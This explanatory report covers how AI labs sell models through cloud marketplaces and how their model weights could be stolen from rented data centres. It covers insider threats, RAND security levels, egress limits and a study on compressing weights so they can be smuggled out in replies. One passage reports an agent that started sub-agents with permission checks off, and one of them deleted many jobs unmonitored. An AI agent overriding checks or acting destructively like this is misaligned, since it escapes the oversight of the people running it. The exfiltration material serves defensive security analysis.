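The best public account of marketplace economics is SemiAnalysis's *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). It explains that Anthropic is the seller of record on Bedrock, meaning the company that legally makes the sale. AWS sends the invoice, and Anthropic pays AWS an infrastructure fee, much like rent for the machines, plus a share of the revenue. The deal also has sales thresholds that reward higher volumes.

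Reuters calculated from Anthropic's draft prospectus that the company paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025 on sales of about $2.16 billion, a revenue share of 16 cents per dollar (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). Anthropic records these fees as a sales and marketing cost, so they probably don't include the cost of the machines.

A rough calculation shows why Amazon likes this business. Suppose, for illustration, that one megawatt of Bedrock capacity costs AWS $7.5 million a year to provide, and AWS charges Anthropic a $12 million infrastructure fee for it. The fee alone would give AWS a profit margin of 37.5%. The table adds a 16% revenue share at two levels of sales. The lower level is SemiAnalysis' estimate of annualized sales per megawatt of Claude capacity on Bedrock in early 2026. The higher level is its estimate for all of Anthropic's computing in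 the second quarter.

| Per megawatt, per year | Sales of $26 million | Sales of $42 million |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fee | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Revenue share at 16% | $4.2 million | $6.7 million |
| AWS's profit after costs of $7.5 million | $8.7 million | $11.2 million |
| AWS's profit margin | 54% | 60% |
| Left for Anthropic | $9.8 million | $23.3 million |

AWS spends almost nothing to earn the revenue share, so nearly all of it is profit. SemiAnalysis estimates Bedrock's operating margin in early 2026 at about 55%. In this example, Anthropic gains more than AWS when sales per megawatt rise, because the infrastructure fee stays the same.

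Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also estimate that Bedrock was bringing in $5.5 billion a year by May 2026 and that at least 80 to 90% of its customers used Anthropic's models. By their estimate, Bedrock made up only 4% of AWS's revenue in the first quarter but 30% of the growth in its gross profit over the previous year. These figures come from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to investors, and the $5.5 billion could be either everything customers spent or only the part AWS kept. Amazon's earnings calls are a firmer source for Bedrock's revenue growth, which was 60% in the last quarter of 2025 and 170% in the next, more than quadrupling revenue in six months.

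AWS takes more risk in return. Take-or-pay contracts guarantee its income, whereas its income from Bedrock depends on how many tokens customers buy. AWS also needs enough spare machines to serve them. SemiAnalysis thinks this is why Google sells less Claude than Amazon. Google has to divide its capacity between its own models, its cloud customers and the companies that want its TPUs, and it is adding far less capacity for Claude than Amazon.

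Because Anthropic is the seller, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue, including the cloud company's share. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report that 龙 cites. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it to report the full amount because it sets the price and is responsible for the service. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that US rules permit both methods. The difference was small in 2025, when subtracting the $351 million in fees would have lowered revenue by about 8%. At the same 16%, fees for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.25 billion, so "billions" is fair for a full year at that rate.

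### Why labs accept these terms

A large company usually has to approve a new supplier before its staff can send it money or data. Lawyers review the contract, a security team checks the supplier's controls, and someone sets up accounts and payments. A company that already uses AWS has done most of this for Amazon, so it can add Claude through Bedrock without starting again. Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall because of procurement, governance, networking and data, and seldom because of the model's quality. Microsoft sells services meant to solve these problems, so "most" may be an exaggeration, but Anthropic's sales figures suggest that many customers do prefer to buy through a cloud provider they already use.

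Committed cloud budgets are another reason. Many large companies promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider over several years, usually in exchange for a discount. Claude usage counts toward these commitments on Azure for eligible customers, and InfoQ (2026) reports that the same is true of Claude Platform on AWS. Suppose a company has promised to spend $50 million on Azure by December and is on course to spend $47 million. Its next $3 million of Claude usage through Azure is effectively free, because it would owe Microsoft that money anyway. If it bought the same usage directly from Anthropic, it would pay for it on top of the $50 million.

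Free credits are different from spending commitments. Policht (2026), in *Claude usage in Azure Foundry*, an answer on Microsoft's support forum, warns that Azure's startup credits usually do not cover Claude because Microsoft treats it as another company's product. A startup may therefore be charged for Claude on its credit card even if it has a large credit balance.

Some customers can only use services that have passed particular government or industry reviews. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need a service that meets FedRAMP High or Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are security standards for US government and military data, or one that is ready for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Claude Platform on AWS does not offer Anthropic's HIPAA programme, even though customers reach it through the same AWS account, because the approvals depend on who operates the machines.

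Marketplaces also give a lab capacity without a long contract. The cloud company supplies the machines, and the lab pays more for them than it would under a multi-year lease. This would matter a lot to a smaller lab that could not promise a hyperscaler billions of dollars, but it matters less to Anthropic, which has to pay Amazon a large minimum anyway and plans to use some of the new capacity for Claude on Bedrock.

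### What a lab gives up

The revenue share comes out of the lab's margin, at least where customers pay the same price as for direct access. AWS charges Anthropic's normal API prices for Claude Platform on AWS, and Foundry did the same during its preview.

New features reach some marketplaces late, though new models can arrive almost immediately. AWS announced Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock within minutes of its release in June 2026, but features on Bedrock follow AWS's own release schedule. Anthropic's documentation lists Anthropic's experimental features and Agent Skills (packaged instructions for tasks such as making spreadsheets) as unavailable there. On Foundry, the Azure-hosted version lacks some features and models that the Anthropic-hosted version has, although Anthropic wants to close the gap.

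A lab also knows less about its users when the cloud company processes their prompts. It cannot read a conversation to find out why an answer was bad, and it has a harder time spotting abuse that a customer spreads across several marketplaces. On Bedrock, AWS sets the rate limits, so a customer who keeps hitting them has to ask AWS for more capacity.

Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the cloud companies selling its models can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its models. They also collect payments from customers and hold the money for a while before passing it on. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, or about $545 million. A dispute with either company, or a delay in passing on the money, could leave Anthropic short of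 cash even if every customer had paid on time.

With Claude Platform on AWS, unlike on Bedrock, Anthropic receives the prompts, sets the limits and releases most features on the same day as on its own API. Customers still pay through AWS. The service's capacity is separate from Bedrock's, so customers can switch to it when Bedrock is full or down. It doesn't suit customers who want AWS to be the only company handling their data, and for many of them Bedrock is still the better choice.

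### Rules about where data goes

Data location rules limit the countries or networks in which a supplier may process prompts, and retention rules limit how long anyone may keep them. A bank that has already approved AWS to hold its records can use Bedrock more easily than it can approve another company, so labs have a strong reason to let cloud companies run their models.

In mid-2026, Foundry offered Claude with worldwide or US-only processing, but had no European zone. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant on Reddit who said a client, a large Dutch bank, had banned Anthropic's models on Foundry for this reason. An anonymous post is weak evidence about the bank, but Microsoft's documentation confirms that there was no European zone. Even with the Azure-hosted version, automatic checks could send a suspicious prompt to Anthropic's reviewers outside Azure.

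Data retention rules can limit which models a customer can use. On Bedrock, each customer account has a retention mode. The strictest is "none", under which AWS writes no prompts or replies to permanent storage and shares nothing with the lab, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If a model requires a different mode, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error.

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS offered it only in a mode that sent all prompts and replies to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) points out that the data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock. Customers who had chosen Bedrock for that reason had to accept the new rule or stay on an older model. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a critique by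 the security firm Securosis, argues that Bedrock has stopped being a neutral broker, but acknowledges that the requirement came from Anthropic.

Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company was concerned about the 30-day rule and a provision that let Anthropic keep flagged content for up to two years. The restriction covered internal use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Claude models with zero retention remained available. Anthropic therefore probably kept some of this business on its older models.

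The effect on total sales is harder to judge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Fable's retention rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth, but also mentions unpopular Opus models and a strong rival from OpenAI. Anthropic began to relax the rule within about three months of Fable 5's release and still discussed the issue in its October prospectus, which suggests that the losses were large enough to matter.

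In August, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies store the required records in their own cloud. In early September, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described the resulting system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated checks for misuse inside the customer's cloud. Fable 5.1, released that month, also came to Bedrock under a milder rule. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement, AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and Amazon's staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that by 23 November, enterprise customers could keep their prompts and replies on their own servers.

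These changes help customers who object to Anthropic holding their data, but they do less for those who can't allow any stored copy, such as a law firm whose clients forbid it. Popular AI (2026) raised this objection to the August plan in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, because the customer would still have to keep a 30-day record. Customers with such restrictions can get milder terms for OpenAI's models on the same marketplace. For most of those models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its automatic checks flag, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing.

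## Who could take the weights from a rented data centre

A cloud company that rents machines to Anthropic, or runs Claude on its own marketplace, has complete copies of the weights in the memory of its servers. Anyone who took a copy could run the model without the API's safety filters, rate limits and account checks, and Anthropic would have no way to get it back.

The thief would also avoid most of the cost of making the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would still need accelerators and the model's architecture (the plan of how its parts fit together), but might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

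### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level, and a lab at the third level, SL3, can probably stop attackers in the first three classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
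| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

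The framework also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights. To compile the list, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts reported secret cases. The published scores are rough averages of the experts' estimates of how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores are useful for comparing defences, but they do not measure how often thefts succeed.

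At SL3, a lab keeps its weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and gives few people access to them. Most staff can use the model only through interfaces that do not let them copy the weights. The lab also runs a programme to detect insider threats and hires outside experts to attack its defences.

SL4 requires much stronger isolation and physical security. It also requires confidential computing, which protects the weights while the chips are using them, even from the machine's operator.

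For SL5, RAND recommends physical limits on how much data can leave the network, and completely isolated networks for training and research. It also calls for new hardware that could answer requests but never release the weights.

These requirements are hard to meet with cloud hosting. A lab with replicas in several companies' data centres cannot easily keep its weights on a few systems. RAND acknowledges that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a lab can isolate them. It also addresses its recommendations to AI labs and gives less guidance on what a host should do.

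### Which defences belong to the lab and which to the host

Cloud companies split security work with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". The host usually secures the buildings, the hardware and the virtualisation software, which lets several customers share one physical machine. The customer secures its own accounts, programs and data. The table shows how this split applies to the main kinds of attack on weights when a lab rents machines and runs its own serving software.

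| Part of the hosting stack | What an attacker might do | Who controls the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Find a badly protected copy, or steal the file and its key | Shared |
| Identity | Steal a password or login token, or exploit a flaw in the login system | Shared |
| Orchestration | Start an extra replica, or slip a malicious container in beside a real one | Mostly the lab |
| Virtualisation | Break out of another customer's virtual machine, or misuse the host's management tools | The host |
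| Firmware | Alter the built-in code that starts a server or runs its network card | The host and the hardware makers |
| Building | Break in, tap cables, or connect a device to a server | The host or its landlord |
| Supply chain | Tamper with a software library or a component before it arrives | Shared |
| Staff | Bribe or threaten an employee, or get a spy hired | Each company, for its own staff |

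"Shared" usually means that both companies have to do their part. For example, the lab decides which accounts may use an encryption key, but the host often runs the service that enforces that decision. A mistake by either company can allow an attack to succeed.

Whoever controls a lower layer can often get around the defences above it. Someone who can read a running server's memory, for example, finds the weights already decrypted and doesn't need the key. The host's control of virtualisation, firmware and the building therefore matters more than the table might suggest.

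The division also varies with the hosting arrangement. On Bedrock, AWS operates Claude, so it takes over most of the orchestration too. At a dedicated site, one company may own the building, another own the racks, and a third operate the servers, as at Lake Mariner. Google controls nearly every layer when it runs Gemini in its own data centres, though it still depends on suppliers and staff.

### Is renting less secure than owning?

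A hyperscaler has a much larger security team than a lab and years of experience protecting banks and governments. It may also have better technical controls against its own staff. AWS designed Nitro, the system that manages its servers, so that no employee has an administrator account that can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

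Some customers trust hyperscalers with very sensitive work. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds as the hosts of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. All its users need a security clearance and must work from approved networks. A young AI lab would have struggled to build such a facility itself. But these are special sites, so their security is weak evidence of how well protected the ordinary data centres that serve most of Claude's customers are.

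Renting also adds people, sites and software that the lab cannot fully inspect. The number of sites matters because a thief has to succeed at only one. Suppose each site has a 0.5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks are independent. With 20 sites, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

For the 20 sites together to be as safe as a single site with a 2% risk, each would need a risk of about 0.1%. The same would be true if a lab owned all 20 sites, so the added risk comes mainly from spreading the weights widely rather than renting data centres. In practice, the risks are not independent. Sites that share good central defences have a lower combined risk than the formula gives, but one flaw in their common software could expose all of them.

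Anthropic sees the same problem in its own expansion. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of that report, Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting weights will get harder:

- New computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is of uneven quality.
- AI gives attackers new abilities faster than defenders can improve.
- Stealing the weights becomes more attractive as labs close off easier ways to copy or misuse a model through the API.

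### Neoclouds and rival labs as hosts

Anthropic's hosts now include very new companies, such as Volta. A new provider has had less time to build a security team, and fewer outsiders have tested its systems. If it is short of money, it may also delay security work to get machines running sooner.

Neoclouds often rent out whole physical servers. This protects a lab from other customers on the same machine, but the handover between tenants matters more. When Anthropic gives its H200s back to SpaceX, for example, the accelerators' memory will empty when the power goes off, but any weights on the servers' drives would remain. A lab can solve this by encrypting the drives and destroying the key. The provider has to make sure that no tenant has left altered firmware behind for the next one.

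A neocloud with no AI models of its own has less reason to want a customer's weights. A lab that is the only tenant can also negotiate who may enter the building and how guards check them. A well-run neocloud site could therefore be safer than a careless hyperscaler's, though a lab would need to inspect it to find out.

Rival labs supply most of Anthropic's capacity, and they pose a different risk because they have the motive, expertise and accelerators to use stolen weights. A rival could hardly sell a stolen copy of Claude openly, but it could study the architecture or privately use the model to train its own, without the limits Anthropic puts on API customers.

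The rivals that host Anthropic would also have a lot to lose, because Anthropic pays them large sums in rent and some of them own shares in it. Theft ordered by management therefore seems much less likely than theft by a single employee or by an outside attacker who has broken into the host, since the host's losses would not deter either of them.

### The exception for "sophisticated insiders"

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, drew a public argument about these threats. Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, and activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025. The version of the policy then in force required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" before running models that needed ASL-3.

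The policy covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten non-state groups with similar resources.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the promise. Until then, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The new text excluded everyone compromised by a state and all "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defined "sophisticated insiders" as those who have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill.

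Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that ASL-3 was meant mainly to stop many people from using an unguarded model to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the safety filters on almost any question, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also argued that employees did not add much to the risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights.

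The second argument is weak. If one employee posted the weights online, everyone would have an unguarded model, so a small number of possible thieves is only reassuring if each is very unlikely to try. The first argument is better, since thousands of people look for jailbreaks and far fewer could steal weights.

### The dispute of November 2025

Six months later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was breaking this policy. His argument had four steps:

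1. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams and had made no exception for teams at its own cloud providers.
2. Customers could use Claude in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Anthropic had just announced that Claude was coming to Microsoft's cloud. The weights therefore had to be in a large number of ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could send a team to the machines. The team could change the access logs, or divert a new Claude server to a machine it had prepared. Anthropic probably had no cameras in the buildings and no logs it could trust.
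4. With unlimited physical access, a competent team could read the weights from a server's memory. Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing described the protections needed to prevent this, and most were not yet standard in data centres.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud deployment. He would not discuss particular partners. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 change addressed his concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such theft at current levels of AI capability.

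Much of the argument was about the word "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that 50 to 100 people would then count as sophisticated insiders. If it included everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines, he thought the number would be 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky thought the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat supported a broader meaning, but he did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

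Karnofsky then wrote that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead. Under his definition, a data centre employee who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise covers an attack by that person.

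Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such employees, though he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be that well protected. By then their disagreement was mostly factual, and neither could settle it with public evidence.

Another participant defended the cloud companies, citing the review of Nitro and arguing that someone in a server room cannot simply log in and take data. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such controls. Both points can be true, because a system may have no employee login and still be vulnerable to someone who attaches equipment to it.

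### How likely is such a theft?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had an espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The 6% did not account for the chance that an attempt would fail.

He also gave an example of when theft might pay. Suppose 30% of a company's share price depends on having the best AI model, and stolen weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is

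0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the company's value

If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the company gains on average unless getting caught would cost it more than 30% of its value. A critic objected that executives do not treat a serious crime as a business calculation, because they could go to prison. He thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team for attacking its own American customers. Habryka cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for years despite the legal risk.

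The Volkswagen case is good evidence that large companies sometimes commit serious fraud. It is weaker evidence of how often they would steal from a major customer, and both estimates are hard to test. But in its policy, Anthropic promised protection against certain kinds of attacker, however unlikely an attack might be. Habryka said he did not think the company's hosting decisions were especially reckless. His main complaint was about its written commitments, which he thought should mean what they appear to say.

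His reading fit the text better. The footnote about insiders was attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic also referred to employees when it explained the change. A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would make little sense if the standard did not cover the partner's staff.

Habryka did not show that Anthropic had broken its promise. Nobody demonstrated an attack on a machine running Claude, and he inferred the state of the data centres from public information. Anthropic's staff made clear that the company intended its protections to apply in the cloud, but they gave no public evidence that these would stop a host's employees. They also argued both that the policy did not cover the attack and that Anthropic was already well protected against people who might carry it out, and these two defences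 don't fit together well.

In the risk report it published three months later, Anthropic again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights" and still did not state whether a host's employees could be insiders. The report includes corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 protects against.

### Where labs stood in 2026

In the most recent public assessment, an August 2026 report described by ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states with new and undisclosed ways to break in. In RAND's terms, this would put every frontier lab below SL4. This is one company's view of the industry, but the admission about its own defences is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to make itself look weaker.

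Anthropic may not fully meet SL3 either. RAND's SL3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes insiders with access to the relevant systems. The two scales do not match exactly, so this comparison is approximate.

In February, Anthropic published ten of the controls it uses to protect weights. They work mainly in three ways:

- Some stop attackers from using Anthropic's accounts and computers. A second employee has to approve access to weights, for example, and privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Staff use hardware security keys, and their devices run only approved software.
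- Others make stolen passwords or login tokens less useful. Sensitive systems accept only approved devices and reject privileged requests from unapproved network locations.
- The rest make it harder to move the weights or hide an attack. They include limits on outgoing data, restrictions on where anyone can store weights, separation between networks, and central monitoring.

These are sensible defences against a criminal who has tricked an Anthropic employee. They would do less against a technician who opens a server, or a host's administrator who can read the server's memory. The monitoring might detect an intrusion, and the limit on outgoing data might slow the theft, unless the attacker could get around them from inside the building. Anthropic lists physical attacks and attacks on cloud infrastructure among the threats it considers, and it withheld some details for security reasons, so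 it may have stronger controls at its hosts than the public list suggests.

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by April 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its security, because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and its staff were using far more AI agents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

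An AI agent with broad permissions can also create an insider risk. ai.rud.is describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem only through the deletions, because its monitoring did not cover the employee's agents. It believes the deletions were a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

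No weights were lost in that incident, but an agent that quietly copied files would have been harder to notice than one that deleted other people's work. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every use of sensitive clusters.

### What labs have promised

Anthropic's policy contains fewer specific promises about weights than in 2025. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic dropped the detailed lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. It also removed the clause about partners' environments, although a designated officer still has to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

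The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. It argues that if careful labs paused development to improve their security while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace.

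The recommendation is that a lab whose models could automate research should defend against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Labs inside the regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights, which would make it much easier for one lab to host another. No such regime exists yet, so for now a lab that follows the recommendation should assume that a rival host might steal its weights.

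Anthropic has also said it would research protection against the best-resourced attackers. It had begun two such projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The roadmap's goals are public targets that Anthropic can revise, so they are weaker than commitments.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Google also argued that strict security has much less value if only one lab adopts it. Its position is therefore similar to Anthropic's, although it recommends less security for models that could help make weapons.

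The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used its own categories. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needed security controls such as restricted access, several layers of defence and outside audits. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that were strong enough. OpenAI did not tie either category to a RAND level, so outsiders can't easily tell which attackers it expected its controls to stop.

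### Legal duties

The clearest legal duty to protect weights is in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty falls on the provider, so a lab cannot avoid it by renting a data centre. But the Act does not specify which attackers a lab must resist for its security to count as adequate.

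California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Because the law covers both groups, a lab cannot leave out its host's staff by calling them insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, though, so a lab could comply with a fairly modest plan.

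Trade secret law gives labs some further reason to protect their weights. In the United States, a company can claim trade secret protection only if it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a lab that was careless with its weights might struggle to sue a thief. These laws mainly punish people after a theft, which would be little help once copies were online.

### Known leaks

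The best-known leaks of weights happened after companies had shared them, and did not require anyone to break into a data centre. RAND found that by 2024 a leading model had leaked irreversibly once, or perhaps twice. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download a copy online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models.

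A more recent incident at Anthropic involved access to models but not their weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw to get an API key that worked with several models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access for several weeks and that the company learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out.

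There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier lab's weights from a rented data centre. This is some evidence against frequent thefts by criminals, who would probably sell or publish what they took. It is much weaker evidence against thefts by states and rival companies, which would have good reason to keep them secret. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the lab might never notice the theft.

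## Limiting how fast weights can leave the network

A thief who breaks into a server that runs Claude still has to get the weights out of the data centre. The weights of a frontier model probably fill a terabyte or more, while the replies that the server sends to customers are mostly text and take up very little space. A lab can therefore set an egress limit, a cap on the rate at which data leaves its network, just high enough for the replies. Sending out the weights then takes so long that someone is likely to notice.

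Three numbers determine how long the theft takes:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The illustrative model with 1 TB of weights comes to 8 trillion bits, or 8 million megabits. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for home broadband, the theft would take

8,000,000 ÷ 100 = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

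At 1 megabit a second, copying the weights out would take about 93 days, or about 6 days if the thief could first compress them sixteenfold.

The cap can't be lower than the honest traffic. A service that generates 10,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends out

10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000 bits a second, or 0.32 megabits

A thief who used all of that capacity would need 289 days to copy out 1 TB, but customers would stop getting replies. A thief who used a tenth of it would need nearly eight years, or six months if the weights were compressed sixteenfold.

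However, a service that produces 10,000 tokens a second is small, handling about 200 replies at once at the speed Alibaba reported. In February 2024 Altman said OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 GB a day, or about 56 megabits a second. A thief using a tenth of that traffic could send out 1 TB in 17 days without compressing anything. An egress limit therefore protects a large model with few users much better than a popular one.

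A cap on the total amount of data is stronger than a cap on the rate. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB ever leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, however the attack works. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early detailed proposal from February 2024, argued that a lab's best model might produce so little text over its lifetime that such a cap would be practical. It gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to enter the building, and about a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

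One calculation in the proposal was for a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book for every person on Earth. With very strong compression, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-6, but Kimi K3, a large open model of 2026, takes up only 1.56 TB. The books would be more than six times that size, so the case for a total cap looks weaker now than in 2024.

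### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic announced its first egress limits in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the other new controls, of which there were more than 100 in total. Security systems can block outgoing traffic when it is unusually high. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. Setting the limits had already forced its engineers to work out how data was leaving the company's systems, which made intrusions easier to detect.

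Other controls in the set make the weights harder to reach. They include the second employee's approval, known as two-party authorisation, and the limits on staff software, known as allowlisting. Anyone requesting access to the weights must also give a reason, and the permission soon expires. Engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviewers.

Anthropic required the companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, which supports its staff's position, in the November 2025 dispute, that ASL-3 covered cloud deployments. The examples it lists include audit logs, access approval and protection against insiders, but not egress limits, so it is unclear whether Amazon or Google had to cap the traffic from servers running Claude.

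Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, but it has not published how fast it lets data leave, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal the weights. In 2025 it expected that it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

The compression factor is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. In their scenario, an attacker has broken into an inference server and found unencrypted weights, but cannot enter the building. The lab caps outgoing traffic at what customers need and inspects its format, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside ordinary replies to accounts they control.

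Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size because the model must work immediately. A thief can compress further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, which normally use 16 bits per weight. They measured quality mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

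| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

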